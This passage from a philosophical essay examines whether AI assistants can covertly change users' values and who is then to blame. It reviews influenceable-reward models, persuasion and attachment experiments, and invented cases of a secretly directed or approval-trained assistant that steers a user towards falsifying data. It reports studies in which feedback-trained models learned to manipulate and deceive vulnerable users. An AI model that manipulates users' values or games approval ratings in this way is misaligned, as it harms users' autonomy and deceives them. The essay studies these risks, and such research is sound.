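*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives this problem a general mathematical form. The standard model of reinforcement learning has states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and one fixed reward function that scores each step. The paper adds a variable $\theta$ for the person's "cognitive state", which covers whatever affects how she evaluates things. The system's actions can change $\theta$, and each value of $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. One must then choose which reward function to use to score each step.

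Scoring Ana's assistant by her nightly ratings amounts to judging each step by her cognitive state at the time. Over $H$ steps, with $s_t$ for the state of the world and $a_t$ for the system's action at step $t$, the system maximises

$$U_{\text{RT}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob would score seeing the theories at −100 and the system doing nothing at 10. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores further theories at 100. Over two steps, exposing him earns −100 + 100 = 0, and leaving him alone earns 20. Over three steps, exposing him earns 100 and leaving him alone earns 30, so the highest-scoring policy over three or more steps is to convert him.

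A theorem in the paper generalises this to simple cases with two possible reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best the system could achieve without it, every optimal policy over a long enough period causes the change. Ana's case has more than two stages, but the reasoning is similar, since a reward of 10 a night eventually adds up to more than a reward of 6 a night.

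No choice of scoring period removes every incentive to influence people. In the table, a system scored on a single evening would serve Ana's present values. But some harmful influence raises a system's score immediately. Misleading headlines, for example, win clicks today but lose a website its readers' trust later, and only scoring over a longer period would count that loss.

Another idea is to judge every step by the values the person had at the start, $\theta_0$. This protects Bob if he starts out as his ordinary self. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers record his preferences, the system will keep him one and win him back if he changes his mind. The rule can even lead a system to change the values it is meant to serve. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would be miserable if he became one. Judged by his original ambition,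 the best policy is to persuade him to become a poet and then to remain one.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each either permits influence that seems wrong or forbids almost everything. The most cautious rule allows a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. In Bob's case, the only policy that meets this condition is doing nothing.

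The numbers in Bob's case also fit a different story, in which an AI personal trainer nudges a tired woman off the couch. She dislikes the first nudge, but exercise energises her and she then wants more. Many people would approve of the trainer but object to Bob's conversion, although the two cases are mathematically identical. We therefore can't tell from the numbers which influence is acceptable.

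The rewards also can't show whether the influence is covert. The model doesn't represent what Bob knows, so the rewards could be the same whether the system converts him secretly or announces its plan. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions can't directly express a preference about one's own preferences, such as Ana's wish not to become someone who neglects her brother. The variable $\theta$ also covers much more than values, including beliefs and passing moods. The model does explain why a system might change people when nobody asked it to.

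### Does the system have an aim?

Diana designed Ernie to bring about an event she wanted, but Ana's assistant may have done nothing comparable. If training strengthened its flattery because flattery scored well, it could flatter Ana without representing her values.

It could still have an aim in a weaker sense. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* observes that a website's design can fulfil a function even if nobody intended the result. The heart's function is to pump blood, though nobody intended that either. If the flattery survived training because it changed users' values and so raised the ratings they gave, then changing users' values is part of its function. If it survived because annotators liked compliments, the change in Ana's values is a side effect.

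The 2023 paper by Carroll and colleagues reports a stricter definition from Henry Ashton, one of its authors, under which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. An assistant that flattered Ana because it predicted that this would make her more indifferent would meet the definition. To check this, researchers would need to know what the system predicts, which is hard to determine from a language model's internal workings.

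Its behaviour is easier to test. The same paper describes a proposal by Kenton and others to treat something as an agent if it would adapt when its actions affected the world differently. Suppose the flattery begins to make Ana feel guilty about her brother, and her ratings fall. If the assistant keeps flattering her, it has only a habit, but if it switches to recalling old quarrels, and drops those too when they stop working, it is steering her. It may be steering her towards high ratings, with her indifference only a means to them, but this doesn't distinguish it from Diana, since Ernie's character was also a means to the event she wanted.

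The adaptation may also happen outside the conversation. A model with fixed settings might never change its approach to Ana, but if the company regularly retrains it on new ratings, the next version will. The cycle of use and retraining then works like the self-correcting machine in Plum's story. On Deery and Nahmias's account, such a cycle could be the source of what Ana does, even though nobody involved foresees what will happen to her. An operator who instructs an assistant to make its users care less about their families does have an aim in Diana's sense, but far less control over the result than she had.

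## Evidence that AI systems change what people value

Experiments can partly answer whether a real assistant could do to someone what Ana's fictional one does to her. Researchers have measured how conversations with AI affect political opinions, factual beliefs, attachment to the AI and, in a few studies, values or moral judgments. These outcomes are easy to confuse, but someone may miss a chatbot and still care about her brother as much as before.

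### Opinions on political issues

Most of the evidence concerns opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, in which 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved opinions by almost 12 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. In a follow-up to the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

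AI systems can also out-persuade skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

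These are large effects for political persuasion, but people can change their opinions without changing their values. If a model convinces Ana that a rent cap would reduce the supply of flats, she may stop supporting the cap because she still wants people to have somewhere to live.

AI persuasion seems to work largely by supplying facts that bear on what people already want. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the participant's moral outlook. Telling the models to provide facts and evidence worked best, and was 27% more persuasive than telling them to be as persuasive as they could. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point. In the 2026 experiments, the AI was more persuasive than debaters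 who had received extra coaching, but it was no more persuasive than they were when it had to write messages as short and as slowly as theirs.

This makes the influence look less like the drugs and brain devices in the philosophers' stories, because a person can assess a factual claim and reject it if she has time. But when instructed to supply information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, too many for anyone to check in nine minutes. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so some of the persuasion was closer to deception, like the friend's story about the movers.

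Persuasion can affect behaviour as well as opinions. The AI in the 2026 experiments was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. But most people who donate to a children's charity after a short conversation probably already cared about children.

In all these experiments the model argued openly. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested hidden persuasion over a longer period. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while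 the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a policy question with two possible answers, these effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

This is the strongest evidence against the fear that assistants will gradually and secretly change people's minds. Kalla's explanation is that a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation. That limits what the result implies for Ana, because most people probably seldom mention any particular economic policy to a chatbot, but Ana talks to one about her days every evening, and her brother is part of them.

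People also resist some kinds of influence. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, a two-wave experiment with 1,968 people, GPT-4 weakened participants' existing political attitudes but did not strengthen them. Outside experiments, Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that AI is persuading people on the scale the experiments suggest, although political campaigns and intelligence agencies can use it. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that most people will keep consuming little political news and that durable changes in public opinion will remain difficult to produce. All three works are about politics, and a gradual change in how much people care about their families would be much harder to spot than a swing in an election.

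### Factual beliefs

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) measured factual belief. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated the model as more informative and collaborative when it promoted the conspiracy.

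Participants who later received a correction gave up the belief they had gained, as one would expect if the conversation had changed their beliefs about the world but not their values. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them.

A rule against falsehoods would do less about Ana's assistant, which could influence her with a selection of truths.

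### Emotional dependence

A person can also come to want the AI's company. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 2,028 UK adults talked with a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers used a steering vector, an adjustment to the model's internal activity, to make it warmer or colder by a precise amount. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to build a relationship with the user, while the cold versions avoided this. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions a month later.

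At first, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But people who used the warm versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. They were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, though a single conversation had no detectable effect on this inclination.

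Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting an experience more while liking it less, a pattern familiar from addiction research. They classify 23% of participants as showing signs of it. That figure probably includes many people whose changes were very slight, because the researchers sorted everyone into four groups by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell. The comparison between versions is more informative, with about one more person showing the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one.

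In this trial, the inclination to seek AI companionship comes closest to a change in what people care about. It could become a lasting value, but Kirk and colleagues took their final measurements when the four weeks ended, so the trial didn't test this. There is also little sign that the AI displaced other people. The warm versions had no detectable effect on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection, which might roughly capture a growing indifference to one's brother.

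Participants also liked a moderately warm version more than the warmest one and became more attached to it. This is only partly reassuring, because typical models released in 2025 were already fairly close to the level of warmth that produced the most attachment.

After a month with the warm versions, participants were also about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems are really conscious. This belief could change whom or what a person thinks deserves her concern, even though it doesn't in itself change her values.

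### Values and moral judgments

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured values directly with a standard questionnaire developed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Participants read short descriptions of what somebody cares about and rated from 1 to 6 how much that person was like them. The researchers then calculated how much weight each participant gave to personal concerns, such as achievement and independence, relative to social ones, such as tradition and care for others.

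Two hundred US adults read three real dilemmas, one at a time. After writing advice for the person facing each one, they filled in part of a questionnaire. One dilemma was whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner preferred to stay. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The models had instructions to help participants think without recommending anything or advocating any value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

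Let $\mu_{A,1}$ and $\mu_{A,2}$ be the average personal-focus scores, after the first and second dilemmas, of a group that talked with an AI. Let $\mu_{C,1}$ and $\mu_{C,2}$ be the corresponding averages for the group that only read the summary. The estimated effect of the conversation is then

$$\tau = (\mu_{A,2} - \mu_{A,1}) - (\mu_{C,2} - \mu_{C,1})$$

This subtracts the change that would have happened without a conversation. The effect was between 0.31 and 0.43 points for the three models, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, and always toward personal concerns. After the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the effect was close to zero.

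Models instructed to stay neutral all moved people in the same direction, towards the kind of priorities that Ana's assistant encourages. But participants mainly gave more weight to their own success, and did not report a comparable fall in their concern for others. The conversations also took longer than reading the summary, so the extra thinking time may explain part of the effect. Most importantly, the shift disappeared within the same session, so it was more like a passing mood than a change in values.

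Small shifts could still matter if part of each one survived until the next conversation. Suppose every evening's conversation moves Ana by an amount $s$, and a fraction $r$ of her accumulated change is left by the following evening. Over many evenings the total approaches

$$s + sr + sr^2 + \dots = \frac{s}{1-r}$$

If nothing survives, she never moves further than $s$. If half survives, the total approaches $2s$, and if 90% survives, it approaches $10s$. The experiment by Rahman and colleagues had 50 people in each group, too few to detect a small remaining effect, and it didn't test repeated use. They mention accumulation as a question for longer studies.

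*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a lasting effect, though its title is stronger than its evidence. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated the immorality of eight acts from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. After rating each act, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes. In half of these conversations, the chatbot discussed the act and secretly tried to lower the rating if it was above 5 or raise it if it was below. In the other half, it chatted about harmless subjects, such as whether cats are better than dogs.

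When the chatbot argued for a stricter view, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7 when participants rated the acts again 14 to 16 days later. This comparison includes only 26 people, because the others had given no low ratings. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8 at the follow-up, among the 47 people who completed it. Ratings did not change significantly after the harmless chats.

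The chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, but people who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one the second time anyway, which could also explain the change. The harmless chats are an imperfect check on this because they followed both high and low ratings, which would tend to drift in opposite directions and cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out, but choosing the direction of persuasion at random would have been better.

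Even if the effect is genuine, it is a change in how participants judged particular acts. A participant might become more lenient towards the manager because the chatbot suggested excuses for him, while still caring about fairness as much as before. The more lenient participants did not significantly reduce the punishment they thought people deserved, which also suggests the change was narrow.

Rahman and colleagues found only a temporary change in values. Teng and colleagues found a lasting change but did not measure values in general. Older research without AI suggests that changes in values can last. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments that deliberately changed people's reported value priorities, with small to medium effects. They also cite a 30-minute exercise whose effects on values were still detectable four weeks later. An AI could presumably lead someone through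 such an exercise, though a person who knows the exercise is about values has a good chance to assess the result.

### Evidence from ordinary conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how often people hand their moral judgments over to an AI in daily life, which experiments can't show. They used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025, without exposing users' private messages. One category included conversations that could distort a user's value judgments because the user treated the AI as the arbiter of right and wrong, for instance by asking it whether they were a good person.

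Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Milder problems were much more common on personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, and found them for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%, but found none for value judgments.

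Sharma and colleagues say that their figures are probably too low, since people who regret following an AI's advice may never return to tell it so. The problem is worse for values, because a typical sign of distortion was that the user expressed regret or resentment, and she would do so only if she had kept enough of her old values to object. Sally, whom psychologists turned into a wholehearted killer, would have expressed neither. The method also examines one conversation at a time, so it can't detect a change that takes months. Finding no distorted value judgments is therefore weak evidence that no user's values have changed.

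Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Training on such ratings could reward a model for changing users' values. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with the rest.

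No human took part in that experiment, but the later studies support one of its assumptions. The thumbs-up data suggest that real users sometimes reward conversations that could harm their judgment, and the trial by Kirk and colleagues shows that people like a warm AI more at first than they do later. Neither study shows that training on such ratings has produced a model that changes its users' values.

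### Do people notice?

An early experiment found that AI could influence opinions while appearing only to help with writing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side, and their own opinions later leaned the same way.

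Williams-Ceci and colleagues have since tested this more thoroughly. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* describes one of their experiments, in which the assistant suggested phrases in favour of standardised testing as people typed. A comparison group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without the tool. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, the interactive assistant changed attitudes more than the same suggestions did as fixed text, most participants were unaware of the influence, and warning them didn't reduce it. This is fairly good evidence that AI can change opinions without people noticing. Other preparation may work better than those warnings, since *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports some protection.

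The studies closer to values give weaker evidence about whether participants noticed the influence. Teng and colleagues infer that participants didn't notice the chatbot's aim from the fact that they found it as likeable and convincing as one that made small talk. But someone can easily notice that a chatbot is arguing with her and still like it. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, participants' ratings of the AI did not predict whose values shifted, so a person's good opinion of an assistant is a poor guide to its influence on her. Those participants had no reason to expect that a neutral discussion partner would make personal success seem more important, so the influence was covert in the sense that applies to Ana, though nobody intended it and it didn't last.

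Emotional attachment is less hidden. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues reported feeling sad and wanting more AI company, so they knew what they felt, even if they didn't know why.

### Distance from the thought experiments

The studies that come closest to covert value shaping differ in what the AI did and in how long anyone watched for the result:

| Study | Outcome | What the AI did | Length of influence | Last measurement |
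|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalla | Opinion | Argued covertly | Eight weeks | After eight weeks |
| Kirk and colleagues | Attachment | Sought or avoided a relationship | Four weeks | End of the four weeks |
| Teng and colleagues | Moral judgments of particular acts | Argued covertly | Five minutes per act | About two weeks later |
| Rahman and colleagues | Value priorities | Discussed a dilemma neutrally | Up to ten minutes | Same session |

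None of these studies combines a hidden influence, months of use and a lasting change in values. The effects are also far smaller than those in the philosophers' stories. Beth's brainwashers replaced her priorities wholesale, whereas the conversations in Rahman and colleagues' experiment moved people by less than half a point on a questionnaire.

The control is also much weaker. Diana and the neuroscientists who manipulate Plum know what their victims will do, whereas the AI experiments report average effects, which allow individual responses to vary widely. In the comparison with expert debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of people who had opposed a position supported it after talking with the AI. This was a far higher rate than any group of human persuaders achieved, but slightly more than half of the opponents still did not support the position.

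These results don't show that stronger engineering is impossible. Kirk and colleagues used a model much smaller than the leading systems and monitored participants for harm, and Rahman and colleagues told their models not to push anyone in any direction. A closer test would randomly assign people to assistants that either encouraged or discouraged putting themselves first, then measure their values over many months and again long after they had stopped using the assistants. It would be hard to run ethically, because participants who knew enough to give informed consent would also know what to watch for.

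## Four cases of an AI that changes a user's values

No experiment with an AI has changed anyone's priorities as thoroughly as the brainwashers changed Beth's, so asking whether a user changed that much would be to blame requires an imagined case. Some philosophers and AI researchers have compared AI with the manipulation cases, but few apply the whole argument to an AI's users.

### Published comparisons with AI

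In some of this work, the AI is the one with engineered values. In *Carving a Life from Legacy*, Cyr defends Frankfurt's account of free will using fiction about sophisticated AI, such as Isaac Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man". If a machine could act freely on values its makers gave it, then engineered values can't by themselves take freedom away. Conversely, one can also argue that if covert manipulation excuses people, it should excuse machines too, since their designers fixed the desires they act on.

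In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes looks for a way to distinguish an AI that counsels its human users from one that manipulates them, and doesn't find one that he can use. He thinks people assign responsibility by tracing an act back to a free will that has no cause of its own. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people trace the press back to Bob. If somebody brainwashes a man into wanting to rob a bank, people trace the robbery at least partly to the brainwasher. Byrnes regards this way of thinking as incoherent because everyone's deepest desires have causes. One proposal for replacing it is that the AI should inform people without caring what they end up wanting. Byrnes objects that nobody can explain a difficult idea well without caring whether the listener understands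 it, and that changing what people believe often changes what they want.

This is close to the claim that manipulated people don't differ in any relevant way from everyone else. But Byrnes doesn't conclude that nobody is responsible, and a compatibilist would deny that free will has to be uncaused.

In *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will*, Stuart Armstrong uses the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 chose not to report an apparent American missile launch. Suppose we learn that Petrov would have decided differently if he had eaten eggs that morning instead of porridge. Our knowing this doesn't make him less free. But if an AI butler served him porridge in order to fix his decision, Armstrong would call that manipulation. The butler has to serve something, and Armstrong suggests that it should know how its actions affect people's decisions but ignore those effects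 when choosing what to do. This rule for the butler leaves open whether Petrov is any less responsible. He eats the same porridge either way, just as Ernie and his twin live the same life.

Other authors ask whether an AI can manipulate people if nobody intends it to. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* describes an engineer whose algorithm learns to show people extremist videos alongside advertisements for guns, although the engineer expected it to show them what they already liked. Klenk, in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, starts from the victim and counts behaviour as manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way, so the technology needs no intentions. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, argue that recommender systems can limit people's autonomy, partly through manipulation and deception. These accounts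 don't settle whether the user deserves blame for what she does next. If Fischer is right that responsibility doesn't require autonomy, she could be fully to blame even if an AI had damaged her autonomy.

### Marta and the river

Marta is an invented example. She tests river water for a public laboratory, and she is so scrupulous that she once reported herself for mislabelling a sample. She also belongs to a campaign to clean up the river. Over two years she comes to value loyalty to the campaign above honesty. She knows it is wrong to deceive people who trust her figures, but after thinking it over she decides that loyalty matters more. She falsely reports higher pollution readings for a factory that the campaign wants to close, and forty people lose a month's wages.

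Her state of mind on the day is the same in four versions of the story. Only the cause of the change differs:

- *Directed assistant.* A rich supporter of the campaign secretly pays the company behind Marta's AI assistant to make her more loyal. The assistant praises her when she puts the campaign first, tells her admiring stories about people who lied for a good cause, and changes the subject when she has doubts. If one tactic failed, it would try another.
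- *Approval-trained assistant.* Nobody wants Marta to change. The developers trained the assistant on users' ratings, and it learned that campaigners like her rate such conversations highly. She receives the same messages, word for word.
- *Open assistant.* The assistant tells Marta at the outset that it will argue that she overrates honesty. It gives its reasons, answers her objections and sets out the best case for the other side whenever she asks.
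- *Friends and books.* Marta has no assistant. Other campaigners argue with her over supper and lend her memoirs by people who lied to protect their comrades.

The first two assistants call for different precautions. Lang (2025) proposes a personal AI adviser that learns only from its user, which should keep out other people's interests, but grants that it would be hard to verify that an adviser isn't a "Trojan horse" for somebody else's values. This design would shut out the rich supporter but wouldn't prevent the second case, because an adviser that learned only from Marta could still learn to flatter her. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) warns that training tends to reward conversations that feel affirming now, even if they later weaken the user's autonomy and self-understanding.

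### Her will and her reasons

On Frankfurt's view, Marta is to blame in all four versions. Her loyalty moves her to falsify the figures, she wants to be moved by it, and she has no reservations. If she still despised herself for lying, she would fail his condition in every version.

To apply Fischer and Ravizza's account, we have to ask what she would do if her reasons were different. If she would report the true figures when false ones might hide a poison in the town's drinking water, and her other exceptions fit an understandable pattern, then her deliberation responds to reasons, including moral ones. Two years of stories about noble liars could instead have left her unable to see honesty as a reason at all. That would cast doubt on whether she is responsible, but memoirs and suppers could have the same effect.

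Fischer and Ravizza also require that Marta see herself as the source of her acts, and that she base this view on appropriate evidence. With either of the first two assistants, she lacks some important evidence about why the campaign means so much to her. But they apply this requirement to her way of deliberating, and she took responsibility for that long before she had an assistant, so they would probably hold her responsible in these cases too.

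### What bypassed her judgment

Like Beth under the patient dean, Marta changed too slowly to be excused under Mele's 2019 condition, but a historicist can still ask how much of the change came from her own assessment. In the case of the directed assistant, some of it did. Marta thought about the campaign every evening, but praise gave her little to assess, and the assistant steered her away from the doubts that might have made her look at how she was changing. She therefore has some excuse, though a weaker one than Sally's.

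She has the same excuse with the approval-trained assistant, because she received the same messages. De Marco and Cyr (2024) point out in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* that theories based on bypassing don't require a manipulator.

The open assistant gives her no such excuse, because she knew what it was trying to do and could ask for the other side. Her friends may be harder to judge. If they turn cold whenever she defends honesty, they are influencing her in much the same way as the covert assistants. Garnett (2015), in *Freedom and Indoctrination*, argues that a kind of freedom he calls social autonomy is essential to understanding what is wrong with both ordinary indoctrination and more fanciful cases of manipulation. If he is right, a sect is at least as useful a comparison for the assistant as a team of neuroscientists.

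### The source of the false figures

Deery and Nahmias look for the cause that has the most stable link to the act. In Ernie's case, that cause is Diana's wish, because she would have planned around anything that might have interfered.

Marta's rich supporter can't foresee everything, but the assistant can partly make up for this because it talks to her every day. If a phone call distracts her from changing the figures on Monday, the assistant can bring her back to them on Tuesday. So if the supporter wanted false figures, and the assistant would have kept working on Marta until she produced them, the supporter may well be the source of her act.

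This could make her blame depend on facts that seem irrelevant. Suppose the company goes bankrupt the night before she changes the figures. Nobody can now bring her back to the plan if she strays, which seems to make her more clearly the source, although nothing about her is different. De Marco and Cyr raise a similar problem for theories that rely on continued monitoring. They imagine manipulators who die as soon as they have finished their work, and readers still excuse the victims.

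What the supporter wanted also matters. If he only wanted devoted followers and had never heard of Marta's laboratory, his wish has a fairly stable link to her loyalty but a fragile one to the false figures, since she might have worked in a bakery instead. De Marco and Cyr imagine that after Sally kills George, as the psychologists planned, she also kills a neighbour who saw her dispose of the body. The psychologists didn't foresee the second killing, so Deery and Nahmias may be unable to excuse her for it. But De Marco and Cyr suspect that anyone who excuses the first killing will excuse the second.

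With the approval-trained assistant, Marta is probably the source. If she had found talk of loyalty tiresome, the assistant would have learned to talk about something else, so the link between the training process and her loyalty is fragile. This would change if training pushed people towards loyalty whatever they were like at the start, perhaps because loyal campaigners give the highest ratings. Training could have this effect without anyone intending it. De Marco and Cyr report that Gideon Yaffe, who thinks manipulators undermine freedom by keeping their victims on course, allows that a "robotic tutor" could do so without intending to.

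A reader's comment on Armstrong's post suggests a way to tell the difference. If customers who ask an AI for help end up with blue shoes whatever kind they wanted at first, the AI is probably manipulating them. Researchers could similarly give Marta's assistant to people with very different values. If nearly all of them came to prize loyalty, the assistant would be steering people towards loyalty. If their values still differed but they all gave high ratings, it would be steering them towards high ratings. But as another commenter points out, a shop may truthfully tell everyone that it has only blue shoes. Users might likewise all reach the same view because it is correct, so the test can't prove manipulation on its own.

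Deery and Nahmias also face a difficulty with the open assistant. If it would have kept producing new arguments until one convinced Marta, its link to her loyalty might be as stable as the directed assistant's. Robyn Repko Waller's view has a similar problem. It holds that a person deserves less blame for an act if somebody else effectively intends it and intervenes to bring it about, unless she intentionally caused that person to have the intention. De Marco and Cyr object that a man would then be less to blame for breaking his diet if a friend suggested a chocolate bar. They think Deery and Nahmias can avoid the objection because the friend has no robust power over what the man eats. An assistant that can keep producing arguments indefinitely may have such power. But if Marta weighed each argument and could have rejected it, the assistant's persistence seems a poor excuse.

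### The verdicts compared

Pereboom would deny that Marta deserves blame, in the basic sense, in any of the four versions, but he could still recommend different responses. Reproaching her might help her value honesty again if her friends had changed her mind. It would do little good while an assistant was counteracting the reproach every evening, so the first step would be to get her to stop using the assistant.

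The table shows whether Marta deserves blame for the false figures according to each theory.

| Cause of the change | Frankfurt | Fischer and Ravizza | Bypassing | Deery and Nahmias | Pereboom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directed assistant | Yes | Probably | Less than usual | Less or none if the supporter wanted false figures and the assistant would have adapted; otherwise yes | No |
| Approval-trained assistant | Yes | Probably | Less than usual, as with the directed assistant | Yes, unless training favours loyalty itself | No |
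| Open assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it would have argued until it won | No |
| Friends and books | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the friends indoctrinated her | Yes | No |

The most instructive disagreement is over the first two rows. Marta reads the same words in both cases and has the same chance to question them. It is hard to see why a payment she never learns about should make her less to blame, although it certainly makes the supporter morally worse. The bypassing verdict is therefore more plausible here. That verdict reduces her blame without removing it, because she also did a good deal of thinking for herself.

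### A change she could have noticed

Suppose that after six months a colleague reminds Marta about the mislabelled sample and asks what has happened to her, and she shrugs it off. A historicist should now blame her more in the two covert cases, because she had a reason to assess the change and the ability to do so. But if she mentions the remark to the assistant that evening and the assistant persuades her that the colleague is jealous, the warning helps her much less. Deery and Nahmias would need to know whether such a warning could have broken the link between the supporter's wish and the act. Frankfurt and Pereboom would not change their verdicts.

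### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

Marta may also be to blame because of how she came to use the assistant. Philosophers distinguish direct responsibility from derivative responsibility. De Marco and Cyr describe derivative responsibility as responsibility a person has for one thing because she is responsible for another, such as an earlier action. Philosophers call following blame back to the earlier action tracing. For example, a drunk driver can be to blame for a crash because he was in control when he started drinking, he could foresee the danger, and the risk of such a crash made his drinking careless.

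Suppose Marta chose the assistant after reading a warning that people who use it for years often become readier to lie for causes they believe in. Even if its influence completely excuses the act of falsifying laboratory figures taken by itself, she can still bear some blame because of that earlier choice. If the warning said only that the assistant might affect her opinions, she could hardly have foreseen that she would falsify records, so blame could not be traced back to her choice.

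This fits Mele's condition, which excuses only people who didn't consent to the manipulation and aren't responsible for it. Waller would still blame a careless user less, since the user loses that excuse only if she intentionally caused the manipulator's intention. Pereboom would ask what caused the careless choice.

Tracing also affects how much blame Marta deserves. People usually think worse of a driver who aims at a pedestrian than of a drunk driver who hits one. In the same way, someone who carelessly put her honesty at risk deserves less blame than someone who always meant to cheat.

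Marta also made the choice again every evening, more than 700 times in all. She was best able to object in the first few weeks, when she still had her old values, but there was almost nothing to object to yet. By the time there was plenty to object to, she was judging it by her new values. Tracing is therefore most convincing when she had a clear warning before the first conversation.

### Endorsing the change afterwards

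Suppose a journalist then exposes the rich supporter. Marta reads the whole story and says she is glad she changed. A successful manipulator would produce the same response, so her approval doesn't show that the loyalty is really hers. Sharma and colleagues faced this problem when classifying conversations with Claude. They counted a change as genuine moral learning, rather than distortion, if the user reflected on the AI's view, integrated it thoughtfully and felt that it authentically represented her values. Marta could meet all three conditions because the assistant had also changed what seems authentic to her.

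But it would be a mistake to trust only Marta's earlier self. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that an AI that holds people to their present values may prevent experiences that would help them grow. It cites Richard Pettigrew's proposal that a rational person should choose by a weighted combination of the values of her past, present and future selves. Suppose Marta's earlier self would have rated falsifying the figures −9 and her later self rates it 6. With equal weights the average is −1.5, but if her later self counts three times as much, it is 2.25. The proposal is about what to choose, not whom to blame, and a manipulator could exploit it by creating a future self who approves of the manipulation.

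Her endorsement is better evidence if she gives it after a few months away from the assistant and can defend it by appealing to a value the assistant didn't change. For example, she may still care about her father, who worked in a factory like the one she harmed. If she considers what the lost wages would have meant to him and still approves, the loyalty is more plausibly her own.

None of this changes what she knew or how she had changed when she falsified the figures, so her approval can't make her more to blame for that act. Remorse wouldn't excuse her either, since ordinary wrongdoers feel it too. Her approval matters more for what she does afterwards. If she falsifies another set of figures a month after reading the story, she can no longer say the influence was hidden from her.

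### How far Marta resembles Plum

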